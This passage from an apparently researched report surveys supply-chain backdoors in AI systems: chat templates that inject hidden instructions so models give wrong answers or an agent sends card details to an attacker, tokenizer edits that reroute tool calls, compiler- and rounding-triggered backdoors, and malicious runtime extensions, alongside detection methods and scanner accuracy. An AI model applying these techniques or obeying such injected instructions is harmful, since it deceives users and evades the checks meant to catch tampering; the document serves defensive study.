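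You and colleagues also describe their attack as undetectable because the probabilities remain correct. However, a package that forces an unlikely sentence has to choose unlikely tokens repeatedly. Ten tokens with a probability of 1% each would come up in a row by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts, and a trustworthy log of the chosen tokens' probabilities would reveal them. A single switch from "yes" to "no" would leave no such trace. The attack cannot affect a service that always takes the most probable token, since that requires no random number.

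### Does the defence need quantum hardware?

Both teams recommend a quantum random number generator, a device that takes its numbers from unpredictable physical fluctuations. In *DiffusionHijack*, it brought the similarity between images back to normal. The malicious package in these experiments replaces the random numbers rather than predicting them, and the defence worked because it bypassed the replaced function. The researchers prepared the noise separately and passed it to the image generator through an input that accepts external starting noise.

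Ordinary random numbers from a clean machine, delivered the same way, should work just as well. The researchers did not test this, but they found that images made from quantum noise were statistically indistinguishable from those made with an uncompromised ordinary generator. They also concede that random numbers supplied by the operating system or the processor would defeat fixed noise.

You et al. correctly argue that a cryptographically secure generator in software would fail because an attacker could replace the call to it, but the same objection applies to their quantum device. A program needs software to read the device's numbers, and both teams read them from a store they had filled in advance. A package in the same process could replace the function that reads the store, or overwrite the noise just before the model uses it. Any trusted source of noise would work if the compromised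 package could not reach the noise on its way to the model, but a quantum generator does not provide that separation.

### Chat templates

A package can change the text around a model as easily as it can change noise, and so can someone who tampers with the files that accompany the weights. One of these files holds the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into a single text and marks who wrote each part. The template runs on every request and can contain conditions. Whoever controls it can add instructions that neither the user nor the application's developer wrote. A compromised package could alter the template in memory, but the main studies altered the copy that users download with the model.

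In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered chat templates in GGUF, a popular format that stores the template and the weights in one file. When the user's message contained a certain everyday phrase, the altered template placed hidden instructions at the top of the prompt. In one test the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the instructions called for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions across 18 models fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the altered template produced exactly the same prompt as the original. The example of a sentence added at the tokenizer lacked evidence that models usually obey text inserted after the input checks, and these results provide it.

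Fogel and colleagues also gave a web-browsing agent a mock shopping task and wrote the template so that a checkout form triggered the instructions. In all four runs, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In a standard set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's instructions in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third did so in 19%. The third model often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning, so its lower figure is weak evidence that it resists the attack.

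In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler design on six open and three closed models, with success rates of up to 100%. Their template adds the same instruction to every prompt, telling the model to look for the trigger in a text and give the text a certain label if it finds it. Anyone who logs the full prompt will therefore find the instruction in the first request, whereas the instructions in the other study appear only after somebody has used the trigger phrase.

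Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning about either team's files. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and a template that adds a sentence contains neither. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to judge the templates, it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones. Comparing a template with the publisher's original is more promising, because both are plain text and added lines stand out.

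This comparison seems practical on a large scale, although Fogel and colleagues disagree because companies often adapt templates for good reasons and each change would trigger an alarm. The researchers counted only 3,130 different templates among the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A platform could have people read each of those templates once and then examine only new ones.

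### Tokenizer files

A tokenizer's vocabulary pairs each token with a number, usually in a readable file named tokenizer.json. The software uses this list to turn the model's output back into text. If someone changes the text beside a number, the model's output stays the same but the user reads something different. NVIDIA gives an example in which the model correctly answers "deny" but the tokenizer prints "allow". It suggests that a script could edit the file whenever a user starts a new notebook, a document for running code piece by piece. A compromised package could make the same edit.

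*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), a study from the security company HiddenLayer, shows that changing a single tokenizer entry can alter an agent's behaviour. One change sent every web address the model wrote through an attacker's server. Another turned a command for listing files into one that deletes a file of secrets. A third altered the symbol that ends a list of tool calls, so that every list gained an extra call that sent out passwords and keys. The server's reply included an instruction not to mention the extra call, which hid it from the user, but a log of tool calls would still contain it. These changes take effect whenever the model uses the altered token, without a separate trigger, so a short test that includes a web address or a tool call would expose them.

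Changing how a tokenizer splits text can make a model more expensive to run. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, Verma and Zhang took five small models and altered the rules their tokenizers use to join common letter sequences into single tokens. The same text then took between 100% and 128% more tokens. With GPT-2's altered tokenizer, a limit of 4,000 tokens held about 5,900 characters of English, down from 12,500. Verma and Zhang say the models still answered normally, but they measured token counts, speed and cost, not the quality of the answers. The answers probably got worse, because the models had learned from text split in the usual way.

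They also changed the rules that clean up text before the tokenizer splits it. In their demonstration, when a customer answered "yes" to a shop's chatbot, the system downloaded a harmless file used to test antivirus software. The software around the model ran any reply that looked like a command, which is a serious flaw even if nobody has tampered with the tokenizer.

Verma and Zhang recommend checking the hashes of tokenizer files and raising an alarm if the number of tokens per character shifts by more than 10% to 15%. The hash check detects any edit to the file, even of a single word, but it misses a package that leaves the file alone and replaces the tokenizer's function in memory. The tokens-per-character check might still detect a sentence added to a short message, but it would miss one word swapped for another.

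## How can a compiler or runtime change a model's behaviour?

A malicious deep-learning compiler or runtime can add a backdoor without changing the model's weights. Researchers have also built models that behave normally until an uncompromised compiler optimises them, which activates a hidden backdoor. A malicious runtime extension can interfere with training so that the finished weights contain a backdoor.

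### Thompson's compiler

Compiler attacks are older than deep learning. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a C compiler that altered the Unix login program while compiling it, so that the program accepted both the user's real password and a second password that Thompson knew.

Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this addition. But the C compiler was written in C, so each version compiled the next. Thompson therefore wrote a second addition, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both additions into the new version. After compiling and installing this version once, he could delete both additions from the source. From then on, the clean source code compiled into a malicious compiler, which produced a malicious login program.

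Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". No company that serves a model can meet that standard, because it would have to write its own compiler and the compiler used to build it.

### ImpNet

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, applied the idea to deep learning by modifying TVM, a widely used deep-learning compiler. TVM represents a model as a graph, which lists the model's operations and the connections between them, and later turns the graph into machine code. The modified compiler adds a few operations that search the input for a trigger. Their result, d, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and the compiled model in effect returns:

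output = (1 − d) × model's answer + d × attacker's answer

Without the trigger, the second term is zero and the model's answer is unchanged, but when the trigger is present, the first term is zero instead. This design explains why ImpNet succeeded in 100% of tests and had no effect on accuracy.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In a text, it can be the spacing between uses of the word "and". In one example, a filter flagged a violent passage as harmful but accepted a similar passage in which "and" appeared at the right intervals. In a picture, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Each colour value in the patch either equals a fixed value or differs from it by the smallest possible step, which people cannot see. Each pixel has three colour values, so the patch holds 300 yes-or-no choices, and a defender would have to search 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

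The text trigger is much easier to find. The example used seven gaps of up to nine tokens, which allows 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. The chosen pattern did not occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would miss it, but a defender who knew the scheme and tested 1,000 texts a second could try every combination in about 80 minutes. An attacker could prevent this by using a longer pattern.

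ImpNet could reach a victim inside a model someone else compiled or inside a prebuilt compiler. An attacker could also contribute the code to a genuine compiler, for instance as support for a new chip. Only this last route exposes the malicious source code to reviewers, and they might still miss it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed malicious operations inserted into a model's graph.

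Inspecting the compiled model is harder still. Clifford and colleagues took an infected copy of BERT, a language model, and used a tool to reconstruct readable code from its machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines. The names of the added functions gave a clue, since one included the words "sliding window", but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove the names. Retraining the model doesn't help, because the compiler adds the backdoor again the next time it compiles the model.

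Clifford and colleagues propose running each input twice, once with a little random noise added, and comparing the answers. The noise would destroy the picture trigger, so a large difference would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise. The two runs also have to stay separate, because a malicious compiler that handled both together could tamper with the comparison.

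### How an honest compiler changes the arithmetic

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* that the compiler doesn't have to be malicious. They used official, unmodified compilers and put the attack into the model, where it relies on how computers round numbers.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Different processors often add numbers in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. One Nvidia graphics processor returned 0.99999994 and another returned 0.99999905.

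Compilers change the order of operations to save time. One common method, called operator fusion, merges several operations into one so that the processor doesn't have to store and reload the results in between. Chen and colleagues give this example:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1x + 0.2

The two formulas are mathematically equal. But the compiler calculates the constant (0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 in advance, and in Python's default 64-bit arithmetic the result is 0.19999999999999998. If x is 1, the original formula gives 0.30000000000000004 and the fused one gives 0.3. Models usually run with 32-bit or smaller numbers, which have fewer digits and larger rounding errors.

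### Three kinds of equivalence

Because of these differences, "the compiled model does the same as the original" can mean several things. Chen and colleagues define three kinds of equivalence. In the table, M(x) is the original model's scores for each possible answer to an input x, and C(x) is the compiled model's scores. "Argmax" picks the answer with the highest score.

| Kind of equivalence | Requirement | Inputs covered |
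|---|---|---|
| Semantic | M(x) = C(x) | Every possible input |
| Decision | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | Every possible input |
| Observable decision | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | A finite set of tested inputs |

Semantic equivalence is the strictest standard, since every score has to match exactly. Decision equivalence allows the scores to differ as long as the final answer stays the same. Nobody can test every possible input, so developers check observable decision equivalence, usually on a random sample.

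The researchers tested three image classifiers with three compilers: PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime, which also optimises models. They ran each combination on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor, using 100 pictures each time. Some scores differed in every combination, by about a millionth at most, so none achieved semantic equivalence, but the final answers agreed on every picture.

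This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if the original and compiled models disagreed on 3% of ordinary pictures, a sample of 100 would contain no disagreements about one time in twenty. A larger sample would make rarer disagreements easier to detect, but it would still contain only ordinary pictures, and an attacker can choose an unusual one.

### A model built to change when compiled

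Chen and colleagues' attack turns a tiny rounding difference into a different answer. It uses the activation functions between a model's layers, many of which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. A number just below zero and a number just above it are almost equal, but only the second has any effect on the layers that follow.

In simplified form, suppose that a picture with the trigger produces the value v at some point in the original model and v + e in the compiled one, where e is the rounding difference. The attacker adjusts the model so that it subtracts a threshold, t, just before the activation function, with t between v and v + e. The results are:

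- **Before compilation:** v − t is negative, so the activation function outputs zero.
- **After compilation:** v + e − t is positive, so a small signal gets through.

The attacker then trains the remaining layers to give a chosen answer when this signal is present and the correct answer otherwise. The attacker designs the trigger, a small patch in the corner of the picture, to produce larger values than ordinary pictures do, so ordinary pictures stay below the threshold in both versions of the model.

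The researchers tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers and two kinds of hardware. The results for one small model, compiled with PyTorch's compiler for the graphics processor, were typical:

| Measurement | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 87.65% | 87.65% |
| Pictures with the trigger that received the attacker's answer | 10.80% | 100% |

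The model had ten possible answers, so 10.80% is about what chance would produce. The abstract gives the success rate after compilation as 100%, which is slightly too high. Of the 36 combinations, 32 reached at least 99.88%, and the other four, all involving the same model, reached about 97%. On ordinary pictures, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time.

Four backdoor detectors reacted to a conventional backdoor but found nothing suspicious in the uncompiled models. This is unsurprising, because the trigger has no effect until the model is compiled. The paper reports no tests of the detectors on the compiled models, where the backdoor is active. Some detectors need access to a model's internal calculations, and compilation often removes that access. But STRIP, one of the four, only changes the inputs and observes the outputs, so developers could run it on the compiled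 model they intend to deploy.

Testing a compiled model can miss a backdoor if the compiler or hardware differs from what is used in deployment. One backdoored model gave the attacker's answer 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor, but no more often than chance in the other five settings tested. A company that tested this model on an ordinary processor and then deployed it with that compiler on a graphics processor would miss the backdoor. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's compiler has less control, because attacks prepared for one setting worked in others to varying degrees, though one model gave the attacker's answer 100% of the time in all six.

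The attack also worked with two further compilers, including Nvidia's TensorRT, and on two language models that classify text, with success rates of 99% to 100%. Additional training on clean data cut the success rate on three image classifiers from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. The researchers consider this defence insufficient because it needs data and computing power and leaves some of the effect in place, but it would still deprive an attacker of a reliable trigger.

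Checking the files would not reveal this attack, because the compiler's files are genuine and the weights match those the attacker published. The harm comes from combining the two, so a developer has to test the compiled model.

### Natural triggers

Chen and colleagues also searched for what they call natural triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They had not altered these models, which came from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta. For each model, they started with 100 ordinary pictures and adjusted the pixels until the model's two highest scores were almost equal. A rounding difference could then decide which answer scored highest.

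When the original and compiled models disagreed about such a picture, the researchers replaced its least important pixels with random values. They continued as long as the models still disagreed in at least 80% of trials, and called the remaining pixels the trigger. They found triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

This effect gives an attacker less control than a planted backdoor. Suppose a model gives a picture a score of 5.000001 for "cat" and 5.000000 for "lynx". Compilation might reverse the order, but the original scores were already almost equal, and the attacker cannot choose an answer other than the one that came second. With a planted backdoor, the attacker can add a trigger to any picture and replace a confident, correct answer with the one they want.

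The natural triggers were also large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels. If the picture measured 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that would be about half of it, and the trigger would occupy the other half. Someone who controls that much of a picture can often mislead a model without exploiting a compiler.

The 80% threshold is also puzzling, because replacing thousands of pixels at random should normally change the two scores by much more than a rounding error, which would break the tie. The paper does not explain why the disagreement survived. Still, one confirmed disagreement is enough to rule out decision equivalence, and the researchers found one in each of the 31 models. More training did not remove the problem in the smaller models they tested, as expected, since any classifier has inputs on which two answers are nearly tied.

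### Near-ties created on purpose

An attacker can also create a near-tie for a picture chosen in advance. Möller and colleagues changed a model's weights slightly so that its two highest scores for that picture became almost equal. They then searched for further small changes that made two kinds of graphics processor give different answers. They tested three image classifiers on five Nvidia set-ups. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair of set-ups, except with one model on one pair, where the results were identical and there was no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

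This gives an attacker more control than a natural trigger, but less than the backdoor Chen and colleagues planted, because the attacker has to choose the pictures before distributing the model. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four pictures, and the attack became ineffective with more. The attack's main advantage is that it can mislead an investigation. If the victim's main system misclassifies a picture, an engineer who repeats the test on a development machine with a different graphics processor sees the correct answer.

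*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes only the input, not the model. The researchers created inputs that a model answers differently depending on which mathematical library performs the calculations, such as Intel's, Nvidia's or Apple's. Their defence adds a tiny amount of noise derived from a secret key, so the attacker cannot predict how it will affect a near-tie between two possible answers. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, this significantly reduced the number of wrong answers without harming the model's overall performance.

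### Why runtimes give extensions access

The attack in *(A)iSpy* puts malicious code in a runtime extension, which a victim might install from PyPI expecting faster calculations.

Runtimes accept extensions from outsiders because AI models run on many kinds of chip, and no runtime's developers can support all of them alone. Chipmakers therefore supply their own extensions. Any extension, including a malicious one, gets direct access to the numbers in memory, because copying them to a separate, protected area would lose much of the speed the chip provides.

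How much a compromised compiler or runtime can reach depends on the software. These differences matter most during training, when the software repeatedly runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates how changing each weight would affect the error. It then uses the results, called gradients, to update the weights.

| Software | What its interface lets an extension reach |
|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime, training version | Gradients and weights, just before the software updates the weights |
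| PyTorch | Values at particular points where the extension has attached a function, called a hook |
| TensorRT | The inputs to the extension's own operation, while a finished model is running |

ONNX Runtime offers the broadest access because its training version lists the gradients as named outputs. TensorRT offers the narrowest, but an operation that receives the model's final scores can still change the answer. PyTorch's limits apply only to its official interface, so a malicious Python package in the same process can replace PyTorch's functions, as the torch.pi example showed.

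### Making one poisoned picture count

The main attack in *(A)iSpy* increases the effect of poisoned training data. In a conventional data-poisoning attack, an attacker adds pictures that contain a trigger and have the wrong label. The model learns to connect the trigger with that label, but usually only if there are many such pictures. One such picture among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small training images, has almost no effect.

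The attack requires an accomplice to get at least one poisoned picture into the victim's training data. The picture contains the trigger and a faint noise pattern that the malicious extension can recognise. The extension checks every training picture for this pattern. When it finds a match, it removes the noise so that the model learns the trigger and not the pattern. It then inserts the picture into later batches and enlarges its gradients, so the model trains as though the dataset contained many poisoned pictures, even if it contains only one.

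The researchers built the attack into ONNX Runtime and tested it on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer:

| Training data | Without the extension | With the extension | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 94.8% | 66.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.8% | 68.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures was less than two percentage points below that of clean models. A simpler version of the attack, written as a Python script, produced identical figures. Both versions started from the same partly trained models and used the same data and random seed, so their agreement is not an independent replication, but it does show that the attack works inside a real runtime.

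Using so few poisoned pictures also helps the attack avoid detection. Two methods for finding poisoned training data detected at least 90% of the poisoned pictures when these made up 2.5% of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but they missed the poisoned picture when there was only one. The extension does not disguise the backdoor itself, so tests of the finished model can find a crude trigger as easily as before. With a subtler trigger designed to evade such tests, the attack got past all three that the researchers tried.

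Unlike ImpNet, this attack leaves its backdoor in the weights, so the model remains dangerous after its developers move it to clean software. Hashing the weights wouldn't reveal the problem, because the developers have no untampered copy to compare them with. They would have to retrain the model with a different runtime.

The evidence for the backdoor comes from image classifiers that are tiny compared with current language models. The attack works only if the victim trains a model with the infected runtime, using data that the accomplice can influence. A company that only runs downloaded models does not meet these conditions, but it could still be vulnerable to another version, built for TensorRT. In that version, the extension checks each input for the trigger and changes the trained model's scores when it finds one. This leaves the weights clean and requires no poisoned training data.

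### Stolen training recipes and sabotage

The researchers tested a different attack on language models with up to 7 billion weights. The extension recorded the developers' training settings, such as how quickly the weights changed, and hid them in the finished model. One method hid the settings by making tiny changes to the weights. Another trained the model to answer certain innocent-looking questions with code words, so anyone who knew the questions could recover the settings through the model's public interface.

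Both methods recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and training data. Changing the weights barely affected how well the models predicted text. The code words, however, are altered behaviour in the ordinary sense, although they do little harm to users.

The paper probably overstates how much the stolen settings would help a competitor, because it compares them with settings drawn at random from a range of plausible values. In the most extreme case, the random settings made a model much worse than it was before the additional training. A competitor would normally start from published settings that are known to work, so the real advantage would be smaller.

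The extension can also sabotage a model without an accomplice. One method adds noise to the gradients late in training to lower the final accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. Developers could easily blame a loss of that size on poor settings or bad luck, so it would be much harder to notice than the disruption alleged at ByteDance. A cruder method reverses the signs of a few carefully chosen weights in the finished model. Changing fewer than 30 weights reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, from 89.0% to 0.5% on ImageNet.

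### Can file checks or malware scanners find the extension?

Inspecting the exported model does not reveal the training attack. The researchers compared the graphs of a clean ResNet-18 and a backdoored one. Both graphs had 49 nodes (operations), and both files measured 42.65 MB. The models differ only in the values of their weights, because the extension acts only during training and does not need to add operations to the finished model.

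An attack on a finished model has to add operations, but these can be hard to recognise. The optimised graph depends on the software version, settings and hardware, so there is no standard version to compare it with. A company could record the graph on a system it trusts and compare later copies with that record, though any legitimate update might also change the graph.

The researchers also scanned the extension's program files with five malware-detection tools, including ClamAV, with more than 3.6 million signatures of known malware, and YARA, with 12,549 rules. None identified the extension as malicious. Some detected general capabilities, such as searching for files or starting other programs, but harmless software has these too.

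According to the paper, none of the public rules it examined was written for malicious runtime extensions. The scans therefore show a gap in the rules, but not how well the tools would perform with rules that covered such extensions. A rule for this extension would be easy to write once researchers had a copy. A general rule would be much harder, because legitimate extensions also read and change a model's numbers, and a simple test of the extension's activity while it ran did no better than chance.

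## What does software composition analysis find in an AI project?

Software composition analysis (SCA) lists the third-party components in a program and looks each one up in public records of known flaws, malicious releases and licence terms. In a Python project, it works well for packages that the developers have pinned to an exact version. It often misses compiled libraries inside those packages, and it cannot detect a malicious release that nobody has reported.

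Suppose a company builds an image-search service from three packages: Transformers, requests, and Pillow, which opens image files. The developers pin Pillow but accept any recent version of the other two. The finished service also contains three things that they did not list:

- **urllib3**, a package that requests needs for web connections. The installed version has a known flaw.
- **libwebp**, a compiled library for reading WebP images, which sits inside the Pillow wheel and also has a known flaw.
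- **An image model**, which the program downloads from Hugging Face by name when it starts.

### Listing the packages

An SCA tool first reads the manifest, a file such as requirements.txt in which developers list the packages they want. A manifest normally lists only direct dependencies and often allows a range of versions. The tool also looks for a lock file, which package managers such as Poetry write after working out the whole dependency tree. The lock file records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. Many tools save the resulting list as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of components.

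Scanning the manifest and scanning the lock file can give very different results. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, on gym, OpenAI's reinforcement learning library. Gym's requirements.txt named 15 packages, but both tools listed only the five with exact versions. After the researchers used Poetry to create a lock file from the same requirements, both tools listed 32. In the image-search project, a scan of the manifest would therefore list only Pillow, while a scan of the lock file would also list Transformers, requests, urllib3 and everything else in the dependency tree.

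Syft and Trivy made no errors on 65 Python lock files with 1,997 dependencies. The researchers used the lock files as the correct answer, so this result shows that the tools can read a lock file, not that the file matches the software a company is running. Creating a lock file can also take work. Poetry automatically produced one for only 42 of 220 Python projects without one, largely because many used build tools it did not support. Zhou and colleagues suggest alternatives such as uv for those projects.

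Without a lock file, a tool can look up the missing versions in the package index or perform a trial installation. It then records the versions available on the day of the scan, which may differ from those in the running service. In the Python projects examined in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 74.4% of dependencies had this problem because they declared no version. Other tools leave the packages out. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of JavaScript and Rust projects, found that Trivy and Syft produced an empty inventory when there was no lock file. An empty inventory produces no alerts, so a reader could mistake it for a clean result.

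### Libraries hidden in wheels

Neither the manifest nor the lock file lists libwebp. Pillow's developers compile such libraries and copy them into the wheel so that users can install Pillow without a compiler. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) counts 16 of these libraries in Pillow, none of which Syft or its companion scanner Grype detected. *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata* (Larson, 2025) describes a serious case, in which attackers were already exploiting a libwebp flaw elsewhere and could also have reached it through Pillow.

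AI packages are especially likely to contain compiled libraries because they need fast numerical code. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found libraries bundled from other projects in 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages. Through dependencies, these packages affect 28% of PyPI.

After finding a compiled library, a tool also has to work out its version. Of the 50 libraries that packages bundle most often, only 12 contain version text that a simple search can reliably recognise. Even the right version number can mislead, because Linux distributions often fix flaws in an old release of a library but keep its original number. Debian 9, for example, still calls its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL version 1.1.0l, although Debian's revisions have added fixes for 25 flaws. A scanner that checks only "1.1.0l"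 will report flaws that Debian has already fixed.

Alexopoulos and colleagues built PyXSieve, a tool that identifies where each library came from. Python's packaging tools edit a library's header but leave its machine code unchanged, so PyXSieve hashes the unchanged part and searches for the hash in a database of libraries from Linux distributions. A match gives the exact distribution package and revision. If there is no match, PyXSieve treats the library as one the developers compiled from its original source and calls the library's own function for reporting its version. The researchers had Claude write the rules for this step, which cost $77 for 657 libraries.

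Researchers compared PyXSieve with four existing tools on 217 bundled libraries. Between 67% and 74% of the flaws that the existing tools reported did not apply to the library being checked. PyXSieve reported no false flaws and found 99.5% of the real ones. These results are partly circular because the researchers used PyXSieve's own hash method to determine the correct answers for 188 of the libraries, although identical machine code is strong evidence of a common origin. They also checked 97 libraries without a match by hand and found that PyXSieve had identified the right version every time.

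### Putting the inventory inside the wheel

A package's developers know which libraries they bundle, so they can list them when they build the wheel. *PEP 770*, which the Python community accepted in April 2025, reserves a folder in the wheel for SBOMs. Auditwheel, the standard tool for copying libraries into Linux wheels, can add an SBOM to that folder automatically. When Larson rebuilt Pillow with a development version of auditwheel, a scanner found all the bundled libraries.

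Later that year, Larson counted over 300 PyPI projects that included such an SBOM (*PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*). Even if all of them bundled outside libraries, 300 would be only about a sixth of the 1,878 packages that Alexopoulos and colleagues found. Other build tools have since added support. Maturin's *SBOM (Software Bill of Materials)* page describes how the tool automatically lists a package's Rust components and the distribution packages that supplied its bundled libraries. Naming the distribution package also helps a scanner recognise flaws that the distribution has already fixed.

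Automatic inventories will still leave gaps because only about half of the packages that bundle external binaries use auditwheel. The others copy the binaries in with their own scripts. Libraries compiled from source may also need a manual entry, because no distribution package supplied them. A scanner also relies on the SBOM being accurate, so it will give a wrong result if the author makes a mistake or deliberately leaves a component out.

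### Matching components with advisories

Once it has a list, the tool searches advisory databases for each component. One of the largest is OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), which records the affected versions of packages from many indexes. The search needs an exact version to be useful. In an example from *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026), OSV returned two flaws for version 77.0.3 of the packaging tool setuptools. A search without the version returned six and did not show which applied.

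Version ranges cause the same uncertainty across PyPI. *PyPitfall* found that 4,655 packages required a dependency version with a known flaw, while 141,044, or 37% of those examined, allowed one. Users of packages in the second group may have the flaw, depending on when they installed the software.

Tools also disagree when they receive exactly the same list. Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, gave five tools and databases the names and versions of packages with flaws recorded in OSV. For 250 PyPI entries, they measured recall, the share that each one reported:

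| Tool or database | Recall on PyPI |
|---|---|
| Snyk | 95% |
| Trivy | 94% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 86% |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 78% |
| OWASP Dependency-Track | 69% |

These figures measure agreement with OSV, which is incomplete. Snyk reported 119 PyPI flaws outside the reference set, and some of them may be real. The tools draw on different databases and handle version ranges differently. Some include a pre-release such as 1.4.0-alpha.1 in an affected range, and others ignore it. A company that relies on one tool will therefore miss some flaws that are already public.

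### Does the program use the flawed code?

A package can contain a flaw in a function that the program never calls. Zhou and colleagues manually checked 113 alerts for 16 projects in four programming languages and confirmed only nine, so 92% were false alarms. One Ruby project received ten alerts about the web features of a large package, but it used only a small, unrelated part of that package. In the four Python projects, they confirmed four of 28 alerts, and all four were in the same project. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for Python, but it suggests that an alert from a version match is often irrelevant.

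Reachability analysis tries to remove these false alarms by tracing calls between functions. In the same sample, it reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones. It therefore removed 68% of the false alarms, although the paper reports 61.9%. Automating the analysis is difficult because most advisories do not name the flawed function. The database for the Go programming language does name it, and an automatic analysis of 12 Go projects reduced 121 alerts to 31.

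For AI software, the analysis also has to follow calls from Python into compiled code. Alexopoulos and colleagues did this by joining a map of the calls in Python with maps of the calls inside compiled libraries. They chose one known flaw in each of ten common libraries and looked for it in the newest releases of popular packages. The results for four of the libraries show how much each step can narrow the search:

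| Library | Packages that bundle it | Flawed, judging by version number | Flawed, allowing for distribution fixes | Flaw reachable from the package's Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 241 | 179 | 102 | 6 |
| curl (file transfer) | 67 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| libxml2 (XML files) | 50 | 45 | 28 | 6 |
| HDF5 (scientific data) | 61 | 47 | 47 | 15 |

Across all ten flaws, the researchers found 39 packages whose own code could reach a flaw. Together, these packages are downloaded more than 47 million times a month. For each one, the researchers wrote a short program that triggered the flawed function, so these findings don't rely only on the call maps. They also found 312 packages that could reach a flaw through a dependency. An attacker would still need a way to send harmful input to the function.

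A call map can also miss real calls, because Python programs often choose which function to call while they are running, and any package can replace another's functions in memory. A "not reachable" result is therefore weaker evidence than a test showing that the function is reachable.

Reachability analysis, which checks whether a program uses the affected code, is the wrong test for malicious packages. The malware in LiteLLM ran from a startup file, whether or not a program called any of LiteLLM's functions. A company should act on an alert about a malicious release even if the analysis finds that its program never uses the package.

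### Reporting or blocking

In the last step, the tool reports its findings or stops the build. Many companies scan every code change and automatically reject builds with severe flaws. If the false-alarm rate is near 92%, most of these rejections would be unnecessary, and developers would learn to ignore them. A better policy would block known malicious releases immediately, block severe flaws that the program can reach, and leave the rest for people to review.

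For the image-search project, the results depend mainly on what the tool examines. The last column assumes that Pillow's wheel contains an accurate SBOM:

| Part of the project | Manifest only | Lock file | Installed packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Transformers and requests | Missed | Listed | Listed |
| Flaw in urllib3 | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| Flaw in libwebp | Missed | Missed | Reported |
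| Model downloaded by name | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Software composition analysis still misses the model because it is not a Python package and the program fetches it only at startup. Common software bill of materials (SBOM) standards were designed for ordinary software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes an extension that adds models and datasets.

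### How accurate are the tools on real Python projects?

Two studies from 2026 tested inventory tools on popular Python repositories. Bhuiyan and colleagues used 200, and Wang and colleagues used 100. Precision is the share of listed components that are correct, and recall is the share of actual components that the tool lists.

| Tool | Precision, 200 repositories | Recall, 200 repositories | Precision, 100 repositories | Recall, 100 repositories |
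|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's SBOM export | 33.7% | 57.3% | 73.8% | 58.5% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% | 14.5% | 24.4% |
| Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| cdxgen | Not tested | Not tested | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| ORT | Not tested | Not tested | 12.0% | 16.9% |

Every tool missed at least a third of the components in both studies. ScanCode, a sixth tool in the smaller study, found none. GitHub's figures in that study cover only 36 repositories, because its export requires the owner to have turned on a particular feature.

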